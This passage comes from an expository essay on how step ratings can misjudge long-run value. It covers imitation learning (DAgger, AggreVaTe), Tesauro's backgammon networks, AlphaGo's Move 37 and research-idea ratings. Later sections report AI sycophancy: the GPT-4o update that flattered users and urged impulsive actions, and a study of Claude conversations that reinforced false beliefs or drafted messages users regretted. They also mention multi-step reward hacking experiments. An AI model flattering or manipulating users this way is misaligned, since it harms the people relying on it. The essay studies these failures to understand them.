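How often one round is enough depends on the task. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2023) found that in many common test environments, a player can act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this to versions of the environments with added randomness. In more than half of them, this rule came close to the best possible performance, and many others needed only two to five steps of lookahead in addition to the random-play values. These studies used computed action values, which are more reliable than human ratings, and the environments are mostly games. Still, a rater may not need to imagine very good play afterwards for the ratings to be useful.

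### Errors where the learner actually goes

The lemma averages the advantages over the new policy's path, so ratings have to be accurate in the situations the learner reaches, which may not be the ones people rated. A program that fits a model to ratings of expert games can only guess at ratings for positions that experts never reach, and its own mistakes may lead it to those positions.

One precaution is to change the policy slowly. Kakade and Langford mix the old and new policies, so that at each step the learner follows the new one with a small probability α and the old one otherwise. If the new policy's actions have a positive average advantage in the situations the old policy visits, a small enough α always improves performance, even if some of the actions are bad. Switching completely can make performance much worse, because the learner may then spend most of its time in situations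 where that average no longer applies.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors compound when a learner copies an expert's actions. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. After one mistake, it may be somewhere the expert never went and do badly for the rest of the task. It has T chances to make that mistake, and each mistake can add loss on up to T steps, so the expected extra loss can reach T²ε. With T = 25 and ε = 0.01, that is 6.25, compared with 0.25 if each mistake affected only its own step.

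More examples from the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person. It kept falling off the track even when the person drove more laps, because the laps were all alike and included no examples of recovering from a mistake. In a Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, the learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the learner had no examples of what to do when right next to one.

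### DAgger and AggreVaTe

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's runs. It then performs the task itself, and the expert says what they would do in each situation it reaches. The learner adds these labels to the earlier ones, trains again on all of them and repeats the process. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

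After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate on the situations collected during training. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. But if one mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

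A fixed collection of rated expert moves does not meet this condition, but TAMER and COACH do without any extra procedure, because their trainers watch the learner and rate what it does.

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell point out that a learner near a cliff might find it easiest to agree with the expert by driving off, since after that even the expert would keep going straight. Their method AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) instead uses the cost of each action. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries an action, then the expert takes over until the end. The learner records the total cost from that action onwards and trains to choose actions with low costs. The expert can also estimate this cost without finishing the task, which amounts to rating the step on the assumption that the expert will take all the later ones.

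The extra cost of the resulting policy, compared with the expert, is at most:

T × (ε_class + ε_regret), plus a term that shrinks toward zero with more rounds

Here ε_class is the average amount per step by which the best policy the learner can represent falls short of the best actions. ε_regret measures how far the policies tried during training fell short of that policy, and it also shrinks toward zero with a suitable learning method. This bound accounts for how serious each mistake is, but AggreVaTe needs a full run to the end for each example, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step.

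AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much better than the learner could ever be. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short road between two cliffs and a longer, safer one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so that road scores well and the learner chooses it. If the learner can't drive that well, it eventually falls off, even though it could have managed the safe road. The rater who assumes best play after SACRIFICE makes the same mistake when the player is weak.

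### Fresh labels for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that repair software. A student model and a stronger teacher model took turns at random within each run, with the teacher acting less often as training went on. At every turn, the teacher supplied the action it would have taken, which the student trained on. The study compared this with training on the teacher's own runs, and with a method in which the student acted alone and the teacher corrected its wording token by token.

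| Share of real software problems solved | Smaller student (4 billion parameters) | Larger student (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone, teacher corrects | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student and teacher take turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's on the student's own path. The difference fell and then rose by about a quarter when the student trained on the teacher's runs, but it stayed low when the two took turns. The student that acted alone also trained on its own path, so fresh labels can't explain the whole gain. Li and colleagues think the teacher's turns helped early on by getting the student out of runs that were making no progress.

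Compounding error is not inevitable, however. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one policy throughout and can represent the expert's. Under these assumptions, the performance gap between plain copying and the expert grows only in proportion to T, and labels on the learner's own path can't improve on that without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues still think such labels help in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture. One may be that real learners often can't represent the expert's policy. The kart's steering, for instance, was a simple linear function of the screen image.

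*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors. Another common approach is to have the robot carry out several actions per decision, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong.

For language-model agents, *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises a different objection. DAgger has the teacher correct every step, although many actions turn out to be right or wrong only later, when a tool returns its result or the task ends. It also uses the teacher's corrections even when they are mistaken. Labelling the student's own path means the teacher corrects the situations the student actually reaches, but it doesn't help the teacher predict which actions will work. The paper's method, SCoRe, instead looks for the first error in the student's run and has the student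 practise from there.

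## Backgammon programs trained on an expert's move scores

In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Gerald Tesauro built programs that learned backgammon from an expert's move ratings. He was a strong player and rated the moves himself. A few years later, he built programs that learned from the results of games. He used similar neural networks for both kinds and tested them against the same opponents, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two training signals.

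In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 checkers each around 24 spaces and off the board. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a space block the opponent from landing there. A win is worth one point, or two if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every turn of lookahead multiplies the positions to consider by about 400. Most players and programs of the time looked only a turn or two ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

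### 3,202 positions scored by one player

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) described the first of these programs, and *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989) gives a fuller account. An ordinary routine listed the legal moves, the network scored each one, and the program played the move with the highest score. For training, Tesauro scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best possible. People find it very hard to put an absolute number on a backgammon position, so the scores were relative, which made them closer to advantages than to action values.

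About 1,250 of the 3,202 positions came from textbooks, with scores that mostly followed the textbook authors' opinions. Another 1,000 came from games Tesauro played against himself. About 800 were positions that the network seemed to have handled badly in games it had played. The remaining 150 or so were made up to correct particular mistakes. Some of the training data therefore covered situations that the learner had reached, as DAgger's data later did by design.

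Tesauro couldn't score every legal move, so he scored the few he thought relevant and tried to include at least one bad move for each roll. Without bad examples, the network would have rated every move highly. The program usually skipped the unscored moves, but sometimes trained the network on them with a random target between −65 and +35. The average target was slightly negative because a move that an expert doesn't mention is more likely to be bad than good.

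Tesauro and Sejnowski tested several versions against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength. They also measured how often each network chose the expert's move in 1,000 new positions.

| Network | Games won against Gammontool | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best version | 59% | 54% |
| Half the training positions, one hidden layer | 58% | 52% |
| No hidden layer | 50% | 49% |
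| No training noise (unscored moves left out) | 45% | 50% |
| No hand-made features | 41% | 49% |

The win rates have margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points. The hand-made features were eight quantities computed in advance, such as the chance of being hit, so the best network's success depended on human knowledge in its inputs as well as in the ratings it learned from. Agreement with the expert predicted playing strength poorly. The last three networks in the table chose his move about equally often but won between 41% and 50% of their games.

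### Sound judgement and serious blunders

The network could make far-sighted moves without looking ahead. In one position, from a match between an earlier program and the world champion, a player had to choose which checker to leave exposed. One move gave the opponent an 11 in 36 chance of an immediate hit, but left two checkers behind that might have to take another risk later. The correct move gave a 13 in 36 chance and removed the later risk. Conventional programs usually got this wrong. The network scored the correct move clearly higher, although its inputs included only the immediate risk. Tesauro and Sejnowski think it had learned the expert's general tendencies from the examples, and they call its style of play "intuitively obvious".

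The network also beat Tesauro 11 to 9 in a 20-game match, but he and Sejnowski attributed this to luck. It made no serious mistake in 11 of the games and won six of them. In the other nine, it made at least one blunder comparable to losing a piece in chess, yet it won five. They thought one or two wins in those nine games would be more typical, giving seven or eight wins out of 20, so they expected it to win only 35–40% of games against experts.

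Some blunders came from the way the network generalised. In one late-game position, a player who was far behind had to hit an exposed checker, because there would probably not be another chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored the hit at 0.95 and a quiet move that strengthened the player's home area at 0.98. Giving the quiet move a large negative score in training didn't help, because so many other examples had trained the network to score moves of this type highly. Correcting the error took about 20 specially made positions. Such positions are rare in ordinary play, so collecting more games at random would have supplied few of them.

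### Neurogammon and the comparison of moves

Tesauro then stopped using numerical scores. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* argues that experts don't naturally think in such scores and that scoring every bad alternative takes too long. Instead, Tesauro played 400 games against himself and recorded only the move he preferred on each turn. The network learned to rank the position after the chosen move above the position after each alternative. This allowed every legal move to contribute to training without random targets.

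A network that only compares pairs could prefer move A to B, B to C and C to A. To rule this out, Tesauro built his network from two matching halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. Ranking the moves by these numbers always gave a consistent order, and either half could be used alone to evaluate a position.

With this method, the program won 64% of its games against Gammontool, up from 59%, and about 42% against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35%. The main network had about 300 adjustable weights, compared with 8,000 for the equivalent move-scoring network. It also made fewer blunders and less serious ones, though Tesauro thought that removing the random targets might explain part of this.

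Tesauro's program Neurogammon also learned by comparing moves, but from recorded expert games rather than the 3,202 scored positions. It won all five matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that no learning program had won a tournament before.

### TD-Gammon: learning from the results of its own games

Tesauro used no expert moves to train his next program, TD-Gammon. The network played both sides, estimating the expected result of each position and choosing the move with the best estimate for the player whose turn it was. It started with random weights, so its first games were random and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in a normal game.

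After each move, the network adjusted its weights by a method called TD(λ), short for temporal difference learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule, which for a single output is:

Δw = α × (Y_next − Y_now) × (∇Y_now + λ∇Y_previous + λ²∇Y_the one before + …)

Here w is the network's weights, α is a small learning rate, and each Y is the network's estimate for one position. The gradient ∇Y is the direction of change in the weights that raises that estimate fastest. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a new estimate corrects earlier ones.

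Suppose the network gives White a 52% chance of winning, and 62% after the next move. The update treats the first estimate as 10 percentage points too low and raises it. With λ = 0.7, the value Tesauro used, it also raises the estimate from one move earlier as if it were 7 points too low, and the estimate from two moves earlier as if it were 4.9 points too low. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back to earlier and earlier positions.

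Each position therefore gets a training signal almost at once, as it would from a human rater, but the signal ultimately comes from game results. The estimates also assume the right continuation policy, because they are estimates of how the game will go if the network itself plays on.

In 1992, Tesauro compared two backgammon networks, one trained on more than 15,000 positions labelled with an expert's preferred move and the other on 200,000 games against itself. Both had the same design and took only the raw board as input, with no hand-made features.

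| Test | Trained on expert choices | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against Gammontool | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| Games won against each other | 45% | 55% |

The expert-trained network still agreed with Tesauro's choices more often. But the self-play network split 10,000 games evenly with Neurogammon, which had hand-made features. When Tesauro gave a self-play network the same features, it won 71% of its games against Gammontool and was still improving, while Neurogammon won about 65%.

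This became the first version of TD-Gammon, which lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading human players. Version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. By then the program also searched two moves ahead, so its later results were not due to the training signal alone.

### Why self-play won

The expert-trained network had learned Tesauro's style of blocking the opponent, which often led to complicated positions that it evaluated badly. The self-play network tended to run and get into tactical fights, and it at least gained experience of the positions its own style produced. A blocking move may be best when Tesauro plays the rest of the game but a poor choice for a network that plays the resulting positions badly.

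The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal, though. At 50 or more moves per game, 200,000 games contain at least ten million positions, hundreds of times as many as the expert labelled, and the learner had reached those positions itself.

In simpler parts of the game, networks learned well from a small number of expert choices. One test covered the final stage, when both sides are taking checkers off and can no longer hit each other, and researchers can calculate the best move exactly. Networks trained on about 1,700 expert choices did as well as the best self-play networks, which needed tens of thousands of games. For races across the whole board, networks trained on about 3,100 choices scored slightly higher than the self-play networks, but that test measured agreement with Tesauro, which favoured the networks trained on expert choices.

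Tesauro rated or chose most of the moves in these experiments himself, so they don't show how well the networks would have done with several raters or a stronger one. The networks were also tiny by later standards. A larger network might have learned the exceptions that the early ones missed, if someone had labelled enough examples of them.

Backgammon may also be unusually well suited to self-play. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a network of similar size without TD(λ). They started with all its weights at zero, made small random changes and had the changed network play the original. If the changed network won enough games, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way toward the changed ones. Their best networks won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, a program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

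Pollack and Blair concluded that TD(λ) helped but wasn't the main reason for TD-Gammon's success. In their network's games, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other. So almost every move could affect the result, and a learner that had blundered could still learn from the rest of the game. The dice also lead self-play into varied positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself may keep repeating a narrow and bad way of playing.

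Pollack and Blair didn't claim that their method was as good as TD learning in general, and Tesauro disagreed with their view that it had matched his 1992 networks. Boyan independently reproduced Tesauro's 1992 self-play results in a 1992 thesis. Pollack and Blair's objection is about how far those results apply to other tasks. A learner that almost never succeeds, or can't recover after an early mistake, learns much less from outcomes than a backgammon program does.

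### What experts had misjudged

TD-Gammon's move choices also pointed to possible errors in expert judgement. For about 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always used the 1 to "slot", which meant moving one checker from space 6 to space 5 and leaving it alone there. The opponent could hit it, but otherwise the player had a good chance of securing a valuable blocking space on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated it higher to split the two rearmost checkers by moving one from space 24 to space 23.

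In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out slotting and splitting many times, and splitting did better. Some top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. Tesauro reported that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

But the experts had been partly right. When an opponent hits the slotted checker, the player who slotted is more likely to end up in a back game, falling far behind and holding spaces deep in the opponent's home area to wait for a late hit. Woolsey (1995) warned in *Opening Rolls* that a program that played back games badly might therefore undervalue slotting. Robertie (2006) recalls in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* that some leading players had the same doubt, and that slotting rose in value as programs got better at back games. Slotting became the preferred move for 2-1 again.

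*How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) gives results for all three rolls from GNU Backgammon, a stronger program. According to *Rollouts of Opening Moves*, GNU Backgammon played out each of these moves 46,656 times. The figures are average points won per game without doubling the stakes.

| Opening roll | Slot | Split | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | +0.0088 | +0.0045 | Slot, by 0.0043 |
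| 4-1 | −0.0063 | +0.0024 | Split, by 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | −0.0031 | +0.0056 | Split, by 0.0087 |

The statistical error is below 0.001 points, not counting errors caused by the program's own play. Robertie calls the slot with 4-1 clearly wrong. Keith notes that the gap has been shrinking as programs improve and might one day reverse. Either way, an expert who always slotted would have lost less than a hundredth of a point on any of these rolls.

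TD-Gammon's first estimate of the slot's value could be wrong in the same way as a human rating, because it was based on a weak back-game player continuing the game. As with SACRIFICE, the move is worth more to a player who can handle the positions that follow.

Experts seem to have made a larger mistake in the final match of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which let him make four moves of four spaces. He used two of them to hit a checker and secure space 4, and the other two to bring a pair of checkers from space 11 to space 7. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon agreed with the first two moves but would have used the other two to bring a pair from space 21 to space 17. By traditional standards, TD-Gammon's choice looked wrong because it gave up a better defensive position and missed a better blocking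 one.

When TD-Gammon played out both choices, its own scored better by nearly a tenth of a point, more than ten times the loss from slotting with 4-1. Most experts accepted the result, and many concluded that they had undervalued space 17. The result again depended on TD-Gammon's own continuations, although by then it played far better than the programs that experts already trusted for most such analyses. If the result is right, all four experts would have favored the worse choice if asked to rate Sylvester's move.

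The expert-trained networks fell short of Tesauro because they failed to reproduce his judgement, and probably not because of misjudgements like these. A perfect copy of him, errors included, would have won half its games against him, but the networks won only about 35% and then 42%. His errors would have mattered more if the networks had come closer to playing as he did.

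## Where step ratings misjudge long-run merit

Consistent errors in ratings can do more harm than random ones, which only weaken the training signal. If a rater regularly prefers steps that look good now but lead to worse results later, the learner will favor those steps and may end up worse off than if it had chosen at random.

### Random error: overrated but still good

Suppose the true worth of the available steps follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and each rating is the true worth plus a random error that also has a variance of 1. The ratings then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-rated of 16 steps scores about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5. Only half of the variance in the ratings comes from true worth, so on average that step is worth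 half its score, or about 1.25.

The winner is therefore heavily overrated, but still far better than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average. With perfect ratings, the winner would have been worth 1.77. Adding candidates or raters improves the result. The best-rated of 1,000 steps is worth about 2.3, and averaging four independent ratings per step raises the worth of the best-rated of 16 from 1.25 to about 1.58.

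These figures depend on the bell curve. If a few rating errors are enormous but true worth never is, the top score among a very large number of steps will usually result from an enormous error, and the step that received it will be about average in true worth.

### Systematic error: when following the ratings does harm

Now let s be a step's visible appeal, which the rater scores accurately, and d its delayed effect, which the rater doesn't see. The step's true worth is s + d. Both have an average of 0. The covariance of s and d, written cov(s, d), is positive if appealing steps tend to have good delayed effects and negative if they tend to have bad ones. If the relationship is linear:

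average worth of a step with appeal s = s × [1 + cov(s, d) / var(s)]

Choosing steps for their appeal lowers true worth exactly when the bracket is negative, that is, when cov(s, d) is below −var(s). With var(s) = 1 and cov(s, d) = −1.5, the bracket is −0.5. On average, the most appealing of 16 steps then has an appeal of 1.77, a delayed effect of −2.65 and a true worth of −0.88.

| cov(s, d), with var(s) = 1 | Worth of the most appealing of 16 steps | Worth of the most appealing of 1,000 steps |
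|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | −0.88 | −1.62 |

In the last row, searching harder for a highly rated step makes the result worse. Adding raters doesn't help if they miss the same delayed effect.

The SAFE and SACRIFICE game can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how good the later play is. Here a move's appeal is its immediate gain, and its delayed effect is what it gains later. The variance of the appeal is 2.25. With weak play afterwards, the covariance between appeal and delayed effect is −0.75, and the more appealing move, SAFE, is better, but with best play the covariance is −6.75 and SAFE is worse.

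A reversal can happen only if delayed effects vary more than appeal does. The covariance between the two must fall below −var(s), and its magnitude can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. Where most of what matters is visible at once, delayed effects may weaken the link between ratings and long-run merit but can't reverse it in this way. Researchers can check for a reversal by comparing early ratings with later results. Choosing highly rated steps helps on average if the two correlate positively and does harm if they correlate negatively.

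### Benefits beyond the rater's foresight

AlphaGo played Move 37 during its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, placing a stone in open space on the fifth line from the edge. The move resembled a shoulder hit, which players normally make closer to the edge. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, took it for a transmission error and named a "more normal move". IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that it felt like a mistake to the announcers and many of the players in the room. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went "against all conventional teaching".

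The teaching is what makes this a systematic error, because other professionals had learned from the same tradition as Redmond.

According to Google, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. That figure doesn't measure how good the move is. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the company that built AlphaGo, explains that the program first learned from experts' games which moves were plausible, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself to learn which ones won. After only the first stage of training, it would hardly ever have tried Move 37. But people do occasionally find such moves. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game.

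Spectators had to wait a long time for evidence of whether Move 37 was good. Hassabis writes that about 100 moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right position. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high from about the middle of the game, but the American Go E-Journal reported that commentators couldn't tell at that point who was ahead. Even the final result was weak evidence about Move 37 by itself, since AlphaGo made more than 100 moves in the game.

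Stronger programs have since provided a better test of the move, which now looks less extraordinary. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a leading Go program, reported that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The developer added that the evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move and the next few, and that other moves were about equally good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) similarly found that KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move.

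The experts were wrong to call the move a mistake, but a learner that followed their ratings and played one of the equally good moves would have lost almost nothing. As with slotting in backgammon, the famous misjudgement was small. Better evidence of serious errors comes from the 60 games that a later version of AlphaGo won against professionals without a loss. KataGo's developer says that in many of those games the human was already doing very badly, by the standards of Go programs, by the end of the opening. Presumably, small misjudgements that professionals shared had added up over dozens of moves.

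A program's ratings can miss a move's later effects too. After Lee's move 78, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and the estimate didn't fall sharply until eight moves later. In both cases, a stronger player could have pointed out the error immediately, but without one, observers had to wait for later moves to reveal it.

### Replies that please now and harm later

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

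GPT-4o's sycophancy came partly from a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

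Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released it. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. A test that did could have exposed the problem before 24 April. Without one, the company needed two days of monitoring after the release to find it.

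This episode is limited evidence about ratings because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. A bad update also shows only that users' ratings can favour the wrong replies when they get too much weight, not that they are misleading overall.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a language model to look for conversations that might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that aren't their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did the average conversation.

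The pattern changed once users had acted and seen the results. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." The thumbs-up rate was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values. These users saw the results soon enough to report them in the same conversation, so asking for the rating after the message had been sent would have revealed much of the error.

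Waiting until users have experienced the consequences doesn't always make their ratings more accurate. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, and most of them went on believing it. They had experienced the consequences without recognising the cause, and would have needed someone to check the facts for them. Showing raters simulated consequences before asking for a score has the same problem if the simulation doesn't expose the falsehood.

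The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation, users chose whether to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Better replies could therefore get higher ratings in general while worse replies get higher ratings in these rare cases. This would still be a problem for a learner that searches for the highest-scoring replies, because it could find the ones that are rated higher than they deserve.

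Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a model trained to score replies using people's choices, for this problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to select among them. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored more disempowering replies higher and didn't reliably discourage them. The prompts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

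### Research plans that look better than they prove

Research ideas allow a cleaner test, because experts can rate a plan and other people can then carry it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The early ratings came from a previous study involving 104 researchers and 49 proposals for each condition, described in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026). Raters didn't know the source of a proposal, and the organisers had standardised the writing style.

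For the follow-up, 43 researchers each took on one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. They spent 103 hours on average building the method, running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
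|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects were carried out, but lower on all four afterwards. With only 19 human and 24 AI projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant on every measure.

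Raters had overestimated the AI ideas as a group. Random error is a poor explanation for the fall in those ideas' scores. The best-rated of 16 steps disappoints because someone picked it for its high rating, but Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, so chance errors should have raised about as many scores as they lowered. Stricter reviewing can't explain the whole fall either, since three of the four scores for human ideas hardly changed.

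Their comments help explain why. Before any results existed, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". This is like rating SACRIFICE by assuming best play afterwards. Once the experiments were finished, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Some plans were also not carried out in full. Six AI ideas called for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. For one of these ideas, the planned human evaluation had been a major reason for the early excitement. But leaving out all six ideas didn't change the main result.

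Within each group, the early scores mostly failed to put the ideas in even roughly the right order. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, which would mean that choosing the ideas rated most exciting did harm, but 24 ideas are too few to establish this. The usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.09, so the true figure could easily be zero.

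The later scores are an imperfect measure of merit because they are still reviewers' opinions, formed soon after a three-month project. *IdeaScientist* (2026) also makes the general point that carrying out an idea tests the skill of whoever does it as well as the idea, so a good idea can fail if it is carried out badly. Here, reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original plans and gave their code the same average score, so a difference in skill probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The study covers only prompting methods, and its AI ideas came from a model that is now far behind the best, so it is better evidence about the reviewers than about what current models can propose.

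Some of the errors were easy to find. A reviewer could have discovered in minutes that one AI plan relied on a dataset that didn't exist. It is harder to check whether a method works, but a small pilot experiment might have exposed the weakest ideas long before someone spent 100 hours on them.

Early judgement did much better in *IdeaReward* (2026). Two raters ranked anonymous summaries of research ideas in 200 sets of two or four, settling disagreements by discussion. The researchers compared the raters' top choice in each set with later conference decisions for half of the sets and later citations for the other half.

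| Outcome | Sets of two: top choice matched | Sets of four: top choice matched |
|---|---|---|
| Conference decision | 88% | 84% |
| Citations | 84% | 82% |

Overall agreement was 84.5%. This is strong, since guessing would match half the time in sets of two and a quarter of the time in sets of four.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. *IdeaReward* extracted its ideas from finished papers. Plans that fail badly rarely become papers, so many of the ideas that look good to a rater but fail in practice were probably missing. A summary written from a finished paper may also reflect what its authors learned while doing the work, and the annotators may have recognised some well-known papers. Conference reviewers and other researchers also respond partly to an idea's appeal, which would raise the agreement even if appeal predicted nothing else. The study is good evidence that people can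 rank ideas that have already worked well enough to become papers. Si and colleagues tested something closer to a step rating, because their raters judged the ideas before anyone knew which plans would work.

### Acceptable steps, bad sequence

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into an update. In the GPT-4o update, the changes included new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may together have made the model sycophantic.

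Step ratings can describe a bad sequence correctly, but only if the rater takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose either of two steps gains 1 point if the learner takes it alone, but taking both loses 3 points in total. A rater who considers each step separately gives both +1. A rater who knows that the learner has already taken one of them should rate the other −4, because it turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3. The correct ratings, +1 and −4, add up to −3, as the performance difference lemma requires.

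The long-run effect of a reply is hard to judge in long conversations. Sharma and colleagues found people who consulted Claude 40 to more than 300 times in one conversation, with questions as minor as whether to shower or eat first. Answering that question once is harmless, but another direct answer after 200 similar questions may deepen a dependence that no single reply created. In other conversations, users built an initial suspicion into an elaborate story of persecution and treated each agreement from the assistant as further proof. Any rater might have approved a sympathetic reply to the first suspicion.

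Such escalation was common but not universal. Sharma and colleagues summarised groups of similar conversations and found that in most groups with a risk of false beliefs, the conversations became more extreme as they went on. In most groups where users handed over moral judgements or decisions about what to do, the conversations stayed at about the same level.

Testing the whole sequence helps only if the test measures the right thing. OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but missed the sycophancy because none of its tests measured sycophancy. Experiments on multi-step reward hacking create the problem deliberately by rewarding a learner for a trick that it can spread over several steps that each look acceptable.

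The equivalent test for a conversation is to have someone other than the user read it from the beginning, which could reveal an escalation while it is still under way. Users are poor judges of this, since they rated the risky conversations above average. Even an outside reader would miss a dependence that builds up over months of separate, unremarkable chats. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time and couldn't follow people across them.

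## Search and rollouts: playing a step out before scoring it

People judged Claude's drafted messages more accurately after sending them, because by then they had seen what happened. If a program can simulate the task, a trainer doesn't have to wait for real consequences. The program can take a step, play on to the end, and score the step by the result. Backgammon players call this a rollout. *Rollouts* (Zare, 2002) describes the simplest form, in which two people play on from the same position many times and write down the results.

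### How rollouts choose a step

Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, used rollouts to choose moves during a game. Given a situation s and a fixed policy π, the program works as follows:

1. It lists the available actions.
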